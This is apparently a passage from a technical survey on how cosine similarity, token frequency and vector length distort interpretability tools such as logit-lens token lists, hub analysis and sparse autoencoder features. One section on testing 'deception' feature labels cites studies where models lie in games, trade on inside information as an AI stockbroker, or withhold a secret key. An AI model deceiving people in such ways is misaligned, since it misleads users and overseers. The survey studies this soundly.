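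Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how much each coordinate contributes to the average cosine between 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They call the coordinates that dominate this average rogue dimensions. A rogue dimension could be harmless if its value hardly varied, since it would then add about the same amount to every cosine. However, even a constant coordinate can change the order of pairs if their contents differ in length, as in the example with 0.96 and 0.90. To test whether rogue dimensions affect the differences between cosines, they removed the coordinates that contributed most, recomputed the cosines, and checked how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

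| Vectors | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Variation explained without the top one | Variation explained without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% | 99% |

In BERT's layer 11, a single coordinate almost entirely determines which pairs of vectors look similar. In GPT-2, the top coordinate accounts for most of the average cosine similarity but little of the variation between pairs, and changing which pairs score highest requires removing three coordinates.

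The models depend on these coordinates much less than cosine similarity does. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero one at a time in the last layers, the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed. The gap between the coordinates' effect on cosine similarity and their effect on predictions was smaller in BERT, where Puccetti and colleagues found that removing outlier dimensions substantially harms performance. Raw cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layer therefore mostly reflects coordinates that the model barely uses there.

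Rogue dimensions responded strongly to the first position in a text and to full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Timkey and van Schijndel's evidence is about anisotropy, and although the full stop is a very common token, they did not separate its frequency from its role as punctuation.

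They also tested whether standardising brought cosine similarities closer to human similarity ratings for 4,577 pairs of words, averaging each word's hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences. It improved the agreement in nearly every layer of every model, except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary so much that they still dominate the cosine. After standardising, the last layers of these models matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers did, although other researchers had concluded that the last layers represent word meaning poorly.

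### Dominant directions in newer models

Some newer models have the same problem. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures in 19 models, including Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The alternatives' advantage over cosine grew with the share of variance held by a single coordinate (rank correlation 0.86).

In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, removing the ten leading principal directions raised the average correlation between cosine similarity and the benchmark labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions barely changed the results. In the other ten models, removing the leading directions made cosine slightly worse, because those directions carried useful information. Most of these ten models were trained to make cosine reflect meaning. Cosine works well after such training, but interpretability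 researchers usually study hidden states that were not trained for this purpose.

Parupudi also rules out vector length as the cause, because scaling every vector to length 1 made no difference. The length of the content component could still matter, because scaling a vector does not change the ratio of its content to the offset.

Only some new models have huge coordinates. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and one OLMo model. In models with large activations in the middle layers, one or two principal components hold 50% to 90% of the variance there, whereas it takes hundreds of components to hold that much in models whose activations grow gradually.

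Two models can have the same high average cosine for different reasons. Holmström and colleagues report an average of 0.99 between random hidden states in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B. But at the layers where they measured the spread, 3,477 principal components were needed to capture 98% of the variance in OPT and only two in Qwen3. Centring would remove the shared offset that mainly causes OPT's high cosines, but it would leave two directions dominant in Qwen3.

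### Common words and human judgement

The best evidence on frequency itself comes from *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022), in which Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared cosines between BERT's hidden states with human judgements. They estimated each word's training frequency from Wikipedia and a collection of books.

Zhou and colleagues' first dataset, Word-in-Context (WiC), consists of pairs of sentences that share a word. Each pair is labeled by whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences, according to sense divisions made by experts. For example, "carry" has different meanings in "You must carry your camping gear" and "Sound carries well over water". For each sentence, they averaged the word's hidden states over BERT's last four layers, and then took the cosine between the two averages. They ran separate regressions for same-meaning and different-meaning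 pairs so that they would not mistake a difference in meaning for an effect of frequency.

Each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the cosine by 0.011 for same-meaning pairs and 0.014 for different-meaning pairs. Frequency alone explained about 13% of the variance in each group. Common words also tend to have more senses, so further regressions controlled for the number of dictionary senses, whether the word was a noun or a verb, and whether it had the same form in both sentences. The effects hardly changed, at 0.010 and 0.013 per doubling. A word a thousand times as common as another would therefore have a cosine about 0.1 lower, even when people judge that it means the same thing in both sentences.

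Averaging token vectors does not explain the pattern. BERT splits many rare words into several tokens, and Zhou and colleagues averaged the vectors of those tokens, which should make rare words look more alike. But the results were nearly identical when they used only the first token's vector.

They counted a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine was above 0.8, a threshold they tuned on the training data. These judgements agreed with the experts' 66% of the time. They then sorted the words into ten equal groups by frequency. In the most common group, the experts judged that 54% of the pairs had the same meaning, while 25% had a cosine above the threshold.

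The second dataset, Stanford Contextualized Word Similarity (SCWS), also has pairs of different words, such as "dance" and "sing", and people rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 10. With the ratings and the number of senses held constant, each doubling of frequency lowered the cosine by 0.016 for two uses of the same word and 0.008 for different words. But frequency accounts for little of the overall disagreement between cosine and the human ratings. Adding it to a model that predicted the ratings from cosine, the number of senses and whether the two words were the same raised the explained variance from 44.3% to 44.6%.

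These controls separate frequency from several confounders, which is more than the studies of text length or rogue dimensions attempt. The controls cannot remove every confounder, because common words occur in more varied contexts and a count of dictionary senses captures only part of that variety. Unlike Puccetti and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues did not train models on text with altered frequencies.

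### Wider clouds of vectors

Zhou and colleagues suspected that common words have more varied hidden states. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten sentences and found the smallest sphere that contained the word's ten hidden states. The sphere's radius correlated with log frequency at 0.62. Among the WiC words, frequency explained 48% of the variance in radius, the number of senses 45%, and both together 58%. The radius explained 17% of the variance in cosine.

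They give a two-dimensional geometric argument for why a wider cloud of hidden states leads to underestimated similarity. A circle of radius r surrounds one word's hidden states, with its centre at distance D from the origin. The vector for a second word, w, points along a line from the origin that just touches the circle. Seen from the origin, the circle covers an angle of 2 arcsin(r/D), and w lies at one edge of that angle. A hidden state counts as similar to w only if it lies within some fixed angle of w. If the circle grows but still just touches the line, a smaller share of it falls within that fixed angle.

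With a cosine threshold of 0.8, the fixed angle is 37 degrees. If r is half of D, the circle covers 60 degrees, and about 61% of hidden states spread evenly over those 60 degrees would count as similar. If r is 0.87 of D, the circle covers 120 degrees and the share drops to 31%.

The argument assumes that the circle still touches the line as it grows and that the hidden states keep the same distribution inside it. It also covers only comparisons between different words, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explain the WiC result, in which common words are less similar to themselves across contexts. They suggest that common words have less anisotropic hidden states.

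### Does a shared offset explain the result?

Zhou and colleagues found that the average norm of a word's hidden states also grows with its frequency. If every word has the same offset, the extra length must come from the content, and by the offset formula, a longer content vector moves the cosine away from 1 and towards c. This would lower the cosines of common words both with themselves and with other words.

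If c is higher for same-meaning pairs than for different-meaning pairs, the formula also predicts that the gap between their raw cosines is the difference in c multiplied by a²/(M² + a²), so the gap widens as the content gets longer. If common words simply had noisier hidden states, the gap would narrow instead. In the simplest published regressions, a word that occurs a thousand times has cosines of 0.90 for the same meaning and 0.86 for different meanings. For a word that occurs a million times, the cosines are 0.79 and 0.72. The gap grows from 0.04 to 0.07, which is consistent with an offset.

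These figures also help explain the 54% and 25%. Both cosines are above the 0.8 threshold for the less common word and below it for the very common word. Much of the underestimation therefore comes from applying one threshold to all words, even though cosines fall steadily as word frequency rises.

This makes a shared offset a good candidate for explaining the effect of frequency, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it. A direct test would centre the hidden states and rerun the same regressions. If the effect disappeared, the offset would be responsible, but if it remained, the wider spread of common words across contexts would be the better explanation. They mention corrections like those of Timkey and van Schijndel only as future work.

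### Discounting the norm

Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues tried to correct the underestimation directly. They attributed it to the norm, because averaged hidden states are longer for common words and cosine divides by length. This explanation is incomplete because a longer vector usually has larger inner products too, so dividing by length lowers the cosine only if the inner product grows proportionally less than the length. A shared offset can cause this, because its contribution to the inner product, M², stays fixed while the content grows.

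If N is the norm of a word's average hidden state and S² is the total variance around that average, the expected cosine between two uses of the word is roughly N²/(N² + S²). A larger N therefore raises the cosine rather than lowering it, so the cosine can fall with frequency only if S grows faster than N. The bounding spheres suggest that S does grow with frequency, but a correlation of 0.62 does not show how fast.

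The correction, called L2 norm discounting, divides the cosine by a factor for each word:

cos_α(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ α(f_x) ‖y‖ α(f_y)), with α(f) = 1 + s(k − log f)

Here f is the word's frequency. Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues fitted s and k on the WiC training data, separately for stop words and other words. For the other words, s is 0.00427 and k is 4.821, so a word with a log frequency of 15 has an α of 0.957. Comparing two uses of this word applies α twice, which raises their cosine by about 9%.

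The discount depends only on word frequency, not on the vector's norm, despite its name. In WiC both vectors belong to the same word, so the discount amounts to a lower cosine threshold for common words. It reduced the slope of cosine against log frequency by 52% for same-meaning pairs and 57% for different-meaning pairs.

On the development data, the share of same-meaning pairs that the method found rose from 0.75 to 0.84, but the share of its "same" answers that were correct fell from 0.64 to 0.61. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 0.68 to 0.71. If half of the pairs have the same meaning, these figures imply that accuracy fell from about 66% to 65%. The method corrects a bias against common words mostly by answering "same" more often. It also answered "same" more often for words of middling frequency, which Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues count as a drawback. They tested the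 method on one dataset and one version of BERT.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) replaced cosine altogether in *Rethinking Word Similarity*. They trained a classifier to recognise words from their hidden states and counted two words as similar if the classifier tended to confuse them. On three benchmarks, this measure correlated better with human ratings than cosine did (0.66, 0.67 and 0.44, compared with 0.59, 0.54 and 0.39). The benchmarks were not sorted by frequency, so these results do not show whether the frequency effect disappeared. The vectors again came from BERT.

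The studies of Qwen, Mistral and other recent models measured anisotropy or text length, so it is still unclear whether cosine also underestimates the similarity of common words in those models. Bernas and colleagues found that common tokens move less, but they measured how embedding vectors change during training. This is compatible with the wider spheres in BERT, which describe how a word's hidden states vary across sentences.

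## Naming a feature by its nearest tokens

Token frequency and vector length can also distort the names researchers give to features when they base a label on the top tokens in a logit-lens list. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) automated a common version of this method in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They applied the logit lens to a feature's decoder direction v, after the model's final normalisation, which gives each token i the score e_i · v. They then gave GPT-4o mini the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and asked for one sentence on what the tokens have in common.

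Finding a feature's nearest tokens takes one matrix multiplication and no text, while finding the texts that activate it requires running the model on a large corpus. But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues have GPT-4o mini label a feature from its list of nearest tokens, they instruct it to disregard any noise in the list. Readers therefore can't tell from the label how many unrelated tokens the list contained, though those tokens would reveal a distortion.

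### How length changes the list

Suppose the feature's vector v has length 1. A token whose vector has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with v has a dot product of 0.6 with v. A token whose vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 has a dot product of only 0.5, so it ranks lower even though its vector points closer to the direction of v. Ranking by cosine would put the second token first.

Inner product and cosine rankings are both useful. Adding αv to the final hidden state raises the score of token i by about α(e_i · v), so the inner product ranks tokens by how strongly the feature promotes them, and a longer vector gets a larger boost than a shorter one at the same acute angle to v. Cosine ranks tokens by how closely their vectors align with v, regardless of length. It is a mistake to interpret an inner product ranking as a list of tokens with similar meanings.

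Ranking tokens by their dot product with a feature's direction can fill the list with long vectors, even when the direction is random. Suppose that in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 1,000 have vectors of norm 2 and the rest have norm 1. If the cosines with a random direction in 768 dimensions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.036, a token of norm 1 needs a cosine of about 0.17 to reach the top ten, and a token of norm 2 needs only half that. About one in 100 of the long tokens reaches the top ten, compared with one in 600,000 of the others, so the long tokens take nearly all ten places even though they make up only 2% of the vocabulary.

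Yamagiwa and colleagues found that rarer tokens in GPT-2 small tend to have longer vectors, so most of these places would go to rare tokens. They would go to common tokens in a model where those have the longer vectors. Frequency matters here only through length, and anything else that makes vectors long would have the same effect.

The length of the vector being read usually matters less, because the final normalisation removes it. Vectors very close to zero are an exception. *Backward Lens* (2024), which applies the logit lens to gradients, reports that they all produce roughly the same list of tokens as a zero vector. This is probably because normalisation adds a tiny constant before dividing, so an extremely short vector stays short and the learned bias determines the list. In GPT-2 medium, rescaling the gradients first gave more tokens related to the target word "Paris" and fewer unclear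 ones such as "VIDIA".

### A small component along log frequency

Token vectors spread much more widely along some directions than others, which makes a list very sensitive to certain parts of a feature. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) measures this spread with a singular value decomposition of the centred unembedding matrix. It gives a set of perpendicular directions q_j and a singular value for each:

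σ_j² = Σ_i (e_i · q_j)²

If a feature has the component c_j along q_j, its squared token scores add up to Σ_j σ_j² c_j². Suppose tokens spread ten times as widely along q_1 as along any other direction, and a feature of length 1 has a component of 0.1 along q_1. That component accounts for 1% of the feature's squared length but half of the variation in its token scores. If q_1 lies close to the log-frequency direction, that half of the variation reflects frequency.

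The effect on a list depends on the sign of the feature's frequency component, which is positive in this example. Suppose a feature raises the scores of its topic words by 1.5 and also contains 0.3b, where b is a vector whose inner product with each token is the token's log frequency plus a constant. The 0.3b term adds 0.3 times the log frequency to each token's score, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Under Zipf's law, a topic word at frequency rank R then scores lower than every unrelated token with a rank below R · e^(−1.5/0.3), or about R/148. A topic word at rank 5,000 scores lower than the 33 most common tokens, which are enough to fill a top-20 list with tokens such as commas, "the" and "and".

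If the feature contains −0.4b instead, a topic word with frequency rank 500 scores below every unrelated token rarer than about rank 21,000, and those tokens make up more than half the vocabulary. This bias toward rare tokens is harder to notice than a bias toward common ones, which puts the same few tokens in every affected list. Rare tokens are so numerous that each list can have different ones.

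### Hubs in predictions and in comparisons

Some tokens, called hubs, appear in many nearest-token lists. To study hubs, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, counted for each point how many other points have it among their 10 nearest neighbours. They called a point a hub if its count reached 100.

The standard explanation for hubs is that distances between random points become almost equal in high dimensions, so a point slightly closer to the mean than the rest becomes the nearest neighbour of many others without resembling any of them. Nielsen and colleagues call such a point a nuisance hub. In their illustration with 300 dimensions, most of 10,000 distances were around 25 and none was below 20.

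They first looked for hubs in the comparison a model makes between a context and its possible next tokens. They gave 50,000 twenty-word passages from each of three text collections to OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, and treated each passage's ten most probable next tokens as its neighbours. In every model and collection, at least one token was a neighbour of more than 10,000 passages. The biggest hubs were line breaks, commas, "the", "and" and "in".

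Nielsen and colleagues prove that these hubs don't arise because distances become nearly equal, which is the usual cause of nuisance hubs. If the distance from a context to a token is 1 minus the token's probability, the average distance is 1 − 1/V for a vocabulary of V tokens, whatever the number of dimensions. The variance of these distances stays above zero unless every prediction becomes uniform, so the distances cannot all become equal. The proof doesn't explain what causes the hubs they found.

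Nielsen and colleagues conclude that hubs in prediction are sensible guesses and that researchers should leave them in. The hubs' counts had a rank correlation of at least 0.63 with token frequency in the collection the passages came from. In every model and collection, models were also more accurate when their top prediction was a hub. Pythia's accuracy on one collection was 39% for hubs and 28% for other tokens. The accuracy figures are weak support, because common tokens are easier to predict anyway. The conclusion is still reasonable, because a model of text with skewed word frequencies has to rank common tokens highly.

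The hubs also seemed to depend on the text. For Pythia's predictions on web text, the correlation with token frequency was 0.71 when the frequencies came from the same collection and 0.25 when they came from a collection of books. Formatting probably explains some of this drop, because the book collection is entirely in lower case and a token such as "The" never occurs in it.

When Nielsen and colleagues compared unembedding vectors by Euclidean distance, the hubs were mostly junk tokens, such as "madeupword0000" in OPT, line breaks followed by long runs of spaces in Pythia, and rows of block characters in Llama. Comparing passages by their hidden states also produced hubs, which were neighbours of passages with unrelated meanings. Nielsen and colleagues call both kinds of hub a nuisance and recommend correcting for them. Four of the five models, all except OLMo, still had many hubs among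 their token vectors when the vectors were scaled to length 1, which makes Euclidean distance give the same neighbours as cosine.

Nielsen and colleagues report that the junk hubs' counts do not correlate with token frequency, but this does not rule out frequency as a cause. Most of Pythia's junk hubs never occurred in the text sample, and a correlation among tokens that nearly all have a frequency of zero cannot show much. In three of the five models, the distances between token vectors were not concentrated in the usual way, so the standard explanation does not fit those models. The clumping of rare tokens that Gao and colleagues predicted is a good candidate, but Nielsen and colleagues did not test it.

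A feature's list of nearest tokens can contain either kind of hub, depending on whether a researcher ranks by inner product or by cosine. *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists*, a blog post on four SAEs for Gemma-2B, reports that under cosine, the tokens closest to the mean token vector came out closest to everything, so nearly every list began with the same hundred or so tokens in much the same order. The post attributes this to a quirk of high-dimensional geometry. A shared offset is a simpler explanation, especially as the post's tool can add the mean token vector to a feature before comparing it with the tokens.

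To correct for this, the post divides each token's cosine distance from the feature by its cosine distance from the mean, which moves the ubiquitous tokens down the list. The user can also raise the first distance to a chosen power. The resulting lists worked well for features that respond to one word. Subtler features required trying several settings, and if someone adjusts the settings until a list looks relevant, that list is no longer evidence for the label.

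### Do early layers favour frequent tokens?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) recorded which token ranked first at each layer of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B, and grouped the tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia. They used tuned lenses that other researchers had trained. A tuned lens applies a learned linear map and bias to each hidden state before the unembedding, and is trained separately for each layer to reproduce the model's final predictions.

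At the first layer of Pythia, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first more than 75% of the time, compared with about 33% at the last layer. About 80% of these early top-ranked tokens had been replaced by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues interpret them as the model's own preliminary predictions, based on word statistics before it has processed much of the context.

With the plain logit lens, they found instead that tokens outside the thousand most common dominated the early layers. They consider this lens unreliable in those layers, and suggest that rare tokens dominate simply because there are tens of thousands of them. Whether common or rare tokens dominate the early layers therefore depends on the lens.

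The tuned lens could itself create a preference for common tokens. Its bias term can reproduce overall token frequencies whatever the hidden state contains, and these frequencies are also the best prediction when the hidden state contains little useful information. In the first of two tests for this artefact, Gupta and colleagues found that each token's average probability under the lens closely matched its average in the final predictions. But training a lens to reproduce the final predictions pushes it toward matching their averages, so this result was likely whether or not the lens created the preference.

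Second, they retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers. This is better evidence because it changes a frequency directly, though only the frequency at which the lens learned from "the". The other common tokens kept their full weight, and a bias that favours them along the log-frequency direction would also favour "the".

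They also argue that a faulty lens should prefer common tokens at every layer. However, a lens should fall back on frequency only where the hidden state is uninformative, so a preference that fades with depth fits both explanations. The experiment does show that a decoder trained to predict well relies on frequency in early layers. To show that the model itself makes early predictions from frequency, researchers would have to remove the frequency component from the early hidden states and check whether later layers had been using it.

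### Taking frequency out of the list

Centring the token vectors cannot change a list ranked by inner product. Replacing each e_i with e_i − ē, where ē is the mean token vector, subtracts the same number, ē · v, from every score. Centring can change a list ranked by cosine, because it changes the lengths and directions of the token vectors.

A second option is to remove the leading singular directions, along which tokens spread most widely. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) tried this on the channels of feed-forward blocks. Each channel has a reader, which determines when it is active, and a writer, the vector it then adds to the residual stream. They projected the writers onto the vocabulary after removing the first k singular directions, for k = 0, 1, 4 and 8, and checked how common the sixteen highest-scoring tokens were.

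In their model with 405 million parameters, they selected the sixteen channels in each block whose writers aligned most strongly with or against their own readers. Before any correction, these channels promoted more common tokens than random channels did, with the typical promoted token having a median frequency rank of 9,249 compared with 11,286. Channels with writers of about the same length had a median rank of 11,033, so length does not explain the difference. Removing leading directions narrowed the gap. The selected channels also favored common tokens in two mid-sized models, but in the smallest model, two of the three comparison groups promoted tokens that were more common than those the selected channels promoted.

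At k = 1, the writers typically kept at least 99.9% of their length, so the part removed was at most about 5% as long as the writer. Any change in the lists at that step came from this very small component. Oh and colleagues measured token frequency but did not vary it, and the leading directions may encode other properties too.

In one of their channels, the writer promotes "them", "the" and "a", but the reader responds to words from microbiology, such as "algae" and "bacteria", so a list of the nearest tokens may reveal little about a feature's subject. Most channels also have little direct effect on the output. Only one in twelve moved the next-token scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two candidates.

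The third correction starts from an "average token". Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, computed it as

ĥ = log(p̂) W⁺

where p̂ lists token frequencies in a large public corpus and W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the transposed unembedding matrix. This is the hidden state whose token scores come closest to the log frequencies. They then removed one singular direction at a time from ĥ and measured how far the scores of the 100 most common tokens moved. The largest changes came from both ends of the spectrum, the directions with the largest and the smallest singular values. Rare and random tokens depended on these directions much less.

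They did not subtract the average token itself. Instead, their method, EmbedFilter, removes both ends of the spectrum and keeps the directions in between. They applied it to text embeddings, vectors that summarise a whole passage, taken from the last layer of three models. The passage in their example explains the logit lens:

| Model | Top six tokens before filtering | Top six tokens after filtering |
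|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | "G", "We", quotation mark, "The", quotation mark with line break, "I" | "Language", "Lens", "anguage", "eca", "agination", " Language" |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | "the", comma, "a", quotation mark, "in", "that" | "activations", "neur", "ambre", "viewpoints", "representations", "sole" |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | comma, "the", "in", "a", opening bracket, "and" | "hidden", "activation", "hidden", "Hidden", "lens", "activ" |

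The filtered lists fit the passage far better, and filtering also raised the average score on 49 embedding benchmarks, from 55.1 to 56.8 for Llama with one kind of prompt. But even the mildest filter removes half of all directions, so the improvement doesn't show the effect of removing frequency alone. The calculation of ĥ also ignores a constant in the log frequencies. Wu and colleagues say this makes no difference, but adding a constant to every log frequency changes ĥ and could change which directions seem to matter.

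Removing the smallest singular directions may make the token list show a feature's topic more clearly but describe its effect on the output less accurately. *The Smallest Singular Directions* found that these directions matter disproportionately for next-token prediction.

It is also unclear how much of this carries over from hidden states to features. A hidden state at the last layer has to include the overall frequencies of tokens, because the model predicts from it. A feature is only one of the many vectors that sum to a hidden state, and it may have no frequency component. The lists from Oh and colleagues are more relevant to naming features, since a writer is also a vector that the model adds to the hidden state.

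### Checking labels by steering

A label from a token list implies that amplifying the feature will make the model write about the labeled topic. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this by amplifying a feature while the model wrote, and doing the same with two random features. They then asked another model which of the three sets of texts matched the label, a choice it would get right a third of the time by guessing. In a separate input test, a model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.

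| Features | Label from activating texts: input test | Label from activating texts: steering test | Label from token list: input test | Label from token list: steering test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, SAE on the residual stream | 57% | 49% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemma-2 2B, SAE on feed-forward blocks | 50% | 35% | 21% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, SAE on the residual stream | 30% | 72% | 18% | 64% |
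| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, feed-forward neurons | 86% | 37% | 71% | 46% |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that labels from activating texts better describe a feature's input, while labels based on the output better describe its effect. For token lists, this holds in every row except the Llama SAE on the residual stream, so in three of the four. In the second row, both kinds of label do little better than guessing in the steering test. Combining the labels from three methods into one description usually does best in that test, reaching 67% in the first row.

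The two kinds of label can also differ completely. One Gemma feature activated on texts about political events, but its token list consisted of words for days, weeks and months. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. The labels were similar in 41 pairs and had no clear relation in 13. In the rest, one label was broader or the two described different aspects of the feature.

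In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) explain much of this by the layer a feature comes from. They took 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, used the logit lens to list each feature's top 20 tokens, and computed two scores. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that appear in its list. The output score measures how probable a listed token becomes when they strongly amplify the feature after a neutral prompt.

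In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both were low. One feature at layer 8, whose list consisted of variants of "primary", had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The list therefore matched what the feature detects but not its effect on the output. Steering with a feature at layer 22, whose list consisted of variants of "hair", produced fluent sentences about hair.

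About 60% of the features had output scores below 0.01. Keeping only features with scores above 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed words in the steered text, while random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. Neither Arad and colleagues nor Gur-Arieh and colleagues sorted their features by the frequency of the listed tokens, so the failures could have causes unrelated to frequency or length.

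### Testing a "deception" label

Suppose a researcher finds a feature whose token list includes "subterfuge", "lying", "deceit" and several odd fragments, and calls it the deception feature. Its numbers are made up, but published studies have tried some of the checks on real features with similar labels.

The researcher first ranks the tokens by cosine as well as by dot product. If "subterfuge" has norm 2 and a cosine of 0.3, it will fall below "lying", which has norm 1 and a cosine of 0.5. Both words fit the label, so the label still holds. If all the deception words drop off the list, they were there because of their vector length. Next, the researcher removes the leading singular directions and compares the deception words with unrelated words of the same frequency. If "masonry" and "kinship" rise and fall along with "subterfuge", the feature may favour words of that frequency, whatever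 their meaning.

The researcher should then count how many other features list the same tokens. With 16,384 features, 20 tokens per list and a vocabulary of 50,000, each token appears in 6.6 lists on average. The presence of "deceit" is informative if it appears in seven lists, but if it appears in 500 it is a hub.

None of this shows that the feature is related to the model deceiving anyone. To test that, the researcher needs to compare the feature's response to honest news reports about fraud with its response to lies that contain no words about lying. A feature that responds only to the news reports represents deception as a topic. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) ran a similar check on SAE features for Google's Gemma models, using a game that rewards lying and examples of an AI stockbroker trading on inside information. The features related to deception and lying did not activate on obvious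 cases of strategic deception.

The last way to check a feature's label is to steer the model with that feature. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used features of Llama 3.3 70B with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". On a truthfulness benchmark, the model scored 0.44 with these features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This supports the labels, though amplifying features can also lower truthfulness by making a model worse at answering questions.

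*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) instead uses steering to choose the features. It counts a response as deceptive if the model does not reveal a secret key, and as non-deceptive if it does. Steering flipped this outcome for 112 features, which the paper labels deception features. But steering a feature could also stop the model from revealing the key by garbling its output, for instance by promoting rare tokens. To rule this out, a researcher would have to read the steered responses and check that the steered model still answers ordinary questions.

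## Sparse autoencoder features that respond to vector length

Vector length can affect which features an SAE finds, as well as the names researchers later give them. The encoder is the part of an SAE that determines which features are active. It gives feature i this score for a hidden state x:

s_i(x) = w_i · (x − b) + c_i = ‖w_i‖ ‖x − b‖ cos(w_i, x − b) + c_i

Here w_i is the feature's encoder vector, b is a learned offset that the SAE subtracts from every hidden state, and c_i is a bias. Apart from the bias, the score is the norm of w_i times the norm of the hidden state after subtracting b, times the cosine of the angle between them. A long hidden state can therefore give a high score to a feature that points in a rather different direction.

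A TopK SAE keeps the k highest scores for each token and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE pools a batch of N tokens and keeps the kN highest scores, so some tokens have many more active features than others. Suppose a batch contains one hidden state of length 50 and another of length 500, and every encoder vector has length 1. A feature with a cosine of 0.4 with the short hidden state scores 20, while a feature with a cosine of only 0.05 with the long hidden state scores 25. In 4,096 dimensions, about 45 of 65,536 random directions would have a cosine of at least 0.05 with the long hidden state, and all of them would rank above the feature with a cosine of 0.4.

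Ignoring biases, the length of a hidden state multiplies all of that token's scores by the same number, so under plain TopK it affects how strongly features activate but not which ones are selected. Differences in norm between encoder vectors can change which features are selected under either rule.

### Scoring by cosine

Naihin and Stambler, who found that swapping directions disturbs a model far more than swapping lengths, replaced the inner product with

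s_i(x) = e^β ‖x − b‖^a cos(w_i, x − b) + c_i

where training sets both β and the exponent a. With a = 0, length has no effect, and with a = 1 the score is an ordinary inner product. In one version all features share an exponent, and in another each feature has its own.

The SAEs have 65,536 features and use BatchTopK with an average of 80 active features per token. They were trained on hidden states from layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, using 500 million tokens. The shared exponent settled at 0.26, so doubling the length of a hidden state raises its scores by about 20%. The individual exponents averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5. All of them started at 0, so their distance from 1 is less informative than if they had started at 1.

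Both kinds of SAE reconstructed the hidden states equally well, explaining 77% of the variance. To check how well single features match human concepts, Naihin and Stambler took eight classification tasks, picked the feature that best predicted the label in each, and measured the accuracy of that feature alone. Over three training runs, the average was 0.667 for the standard SAE and 0.813 for the SAE with individual exponents. One of these runs gave the following results, with the three biography tasks averaged:

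| Task | Inner product | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, individual exponents | Cosine, no length in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.644 | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.978 |
| Programming language | 0.515 | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.784 |
| Profession in a biography | 0.613 | 0.779 | 0.795 | 0.772 |
| News topic | 0.705 | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.720 |
| Product category | 0.712 | 0.713 | 0.715 | 0.675 |
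| Sentiment | 0.915 | 0.924 | 0.880 | 0.795 |

Sentiment is the exception, but only for two of the three cosine versions. Naihin and Stambler suggest that length carries information about sentiment. The table is roughly consistent with this, since the SAE whose scores exclude length did worst, but a single run is weak evidence.

### Does the standard SAE detect length?

To explain the gap, Naihin and Stambler looked for features shared by the two SAEs, meaning features that activate on the same tokens and have similar decoder directions, and found 8,661. The standard SAE's other 55,789 features activated 22 times more on the quarter of tokens with the longest hidden states than on the quarter with the shortest. For the cosine SAE's other features, the ratio was 4.7. When they used only the shared features, the gap in accuracy shrank from 15 points to 2. They conclude that the standard SAE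 spends most of its features on detecting length and never learns the missing content features.

That conclusion is too strong. In another test, a language model described 1,000 features from each SAE. The descriptions successfully predicted when the features would activate for 20.1% of the standard features and 19.2% of those with individual exponents. If most standard features detected only length, the standard SAE should have done worse.

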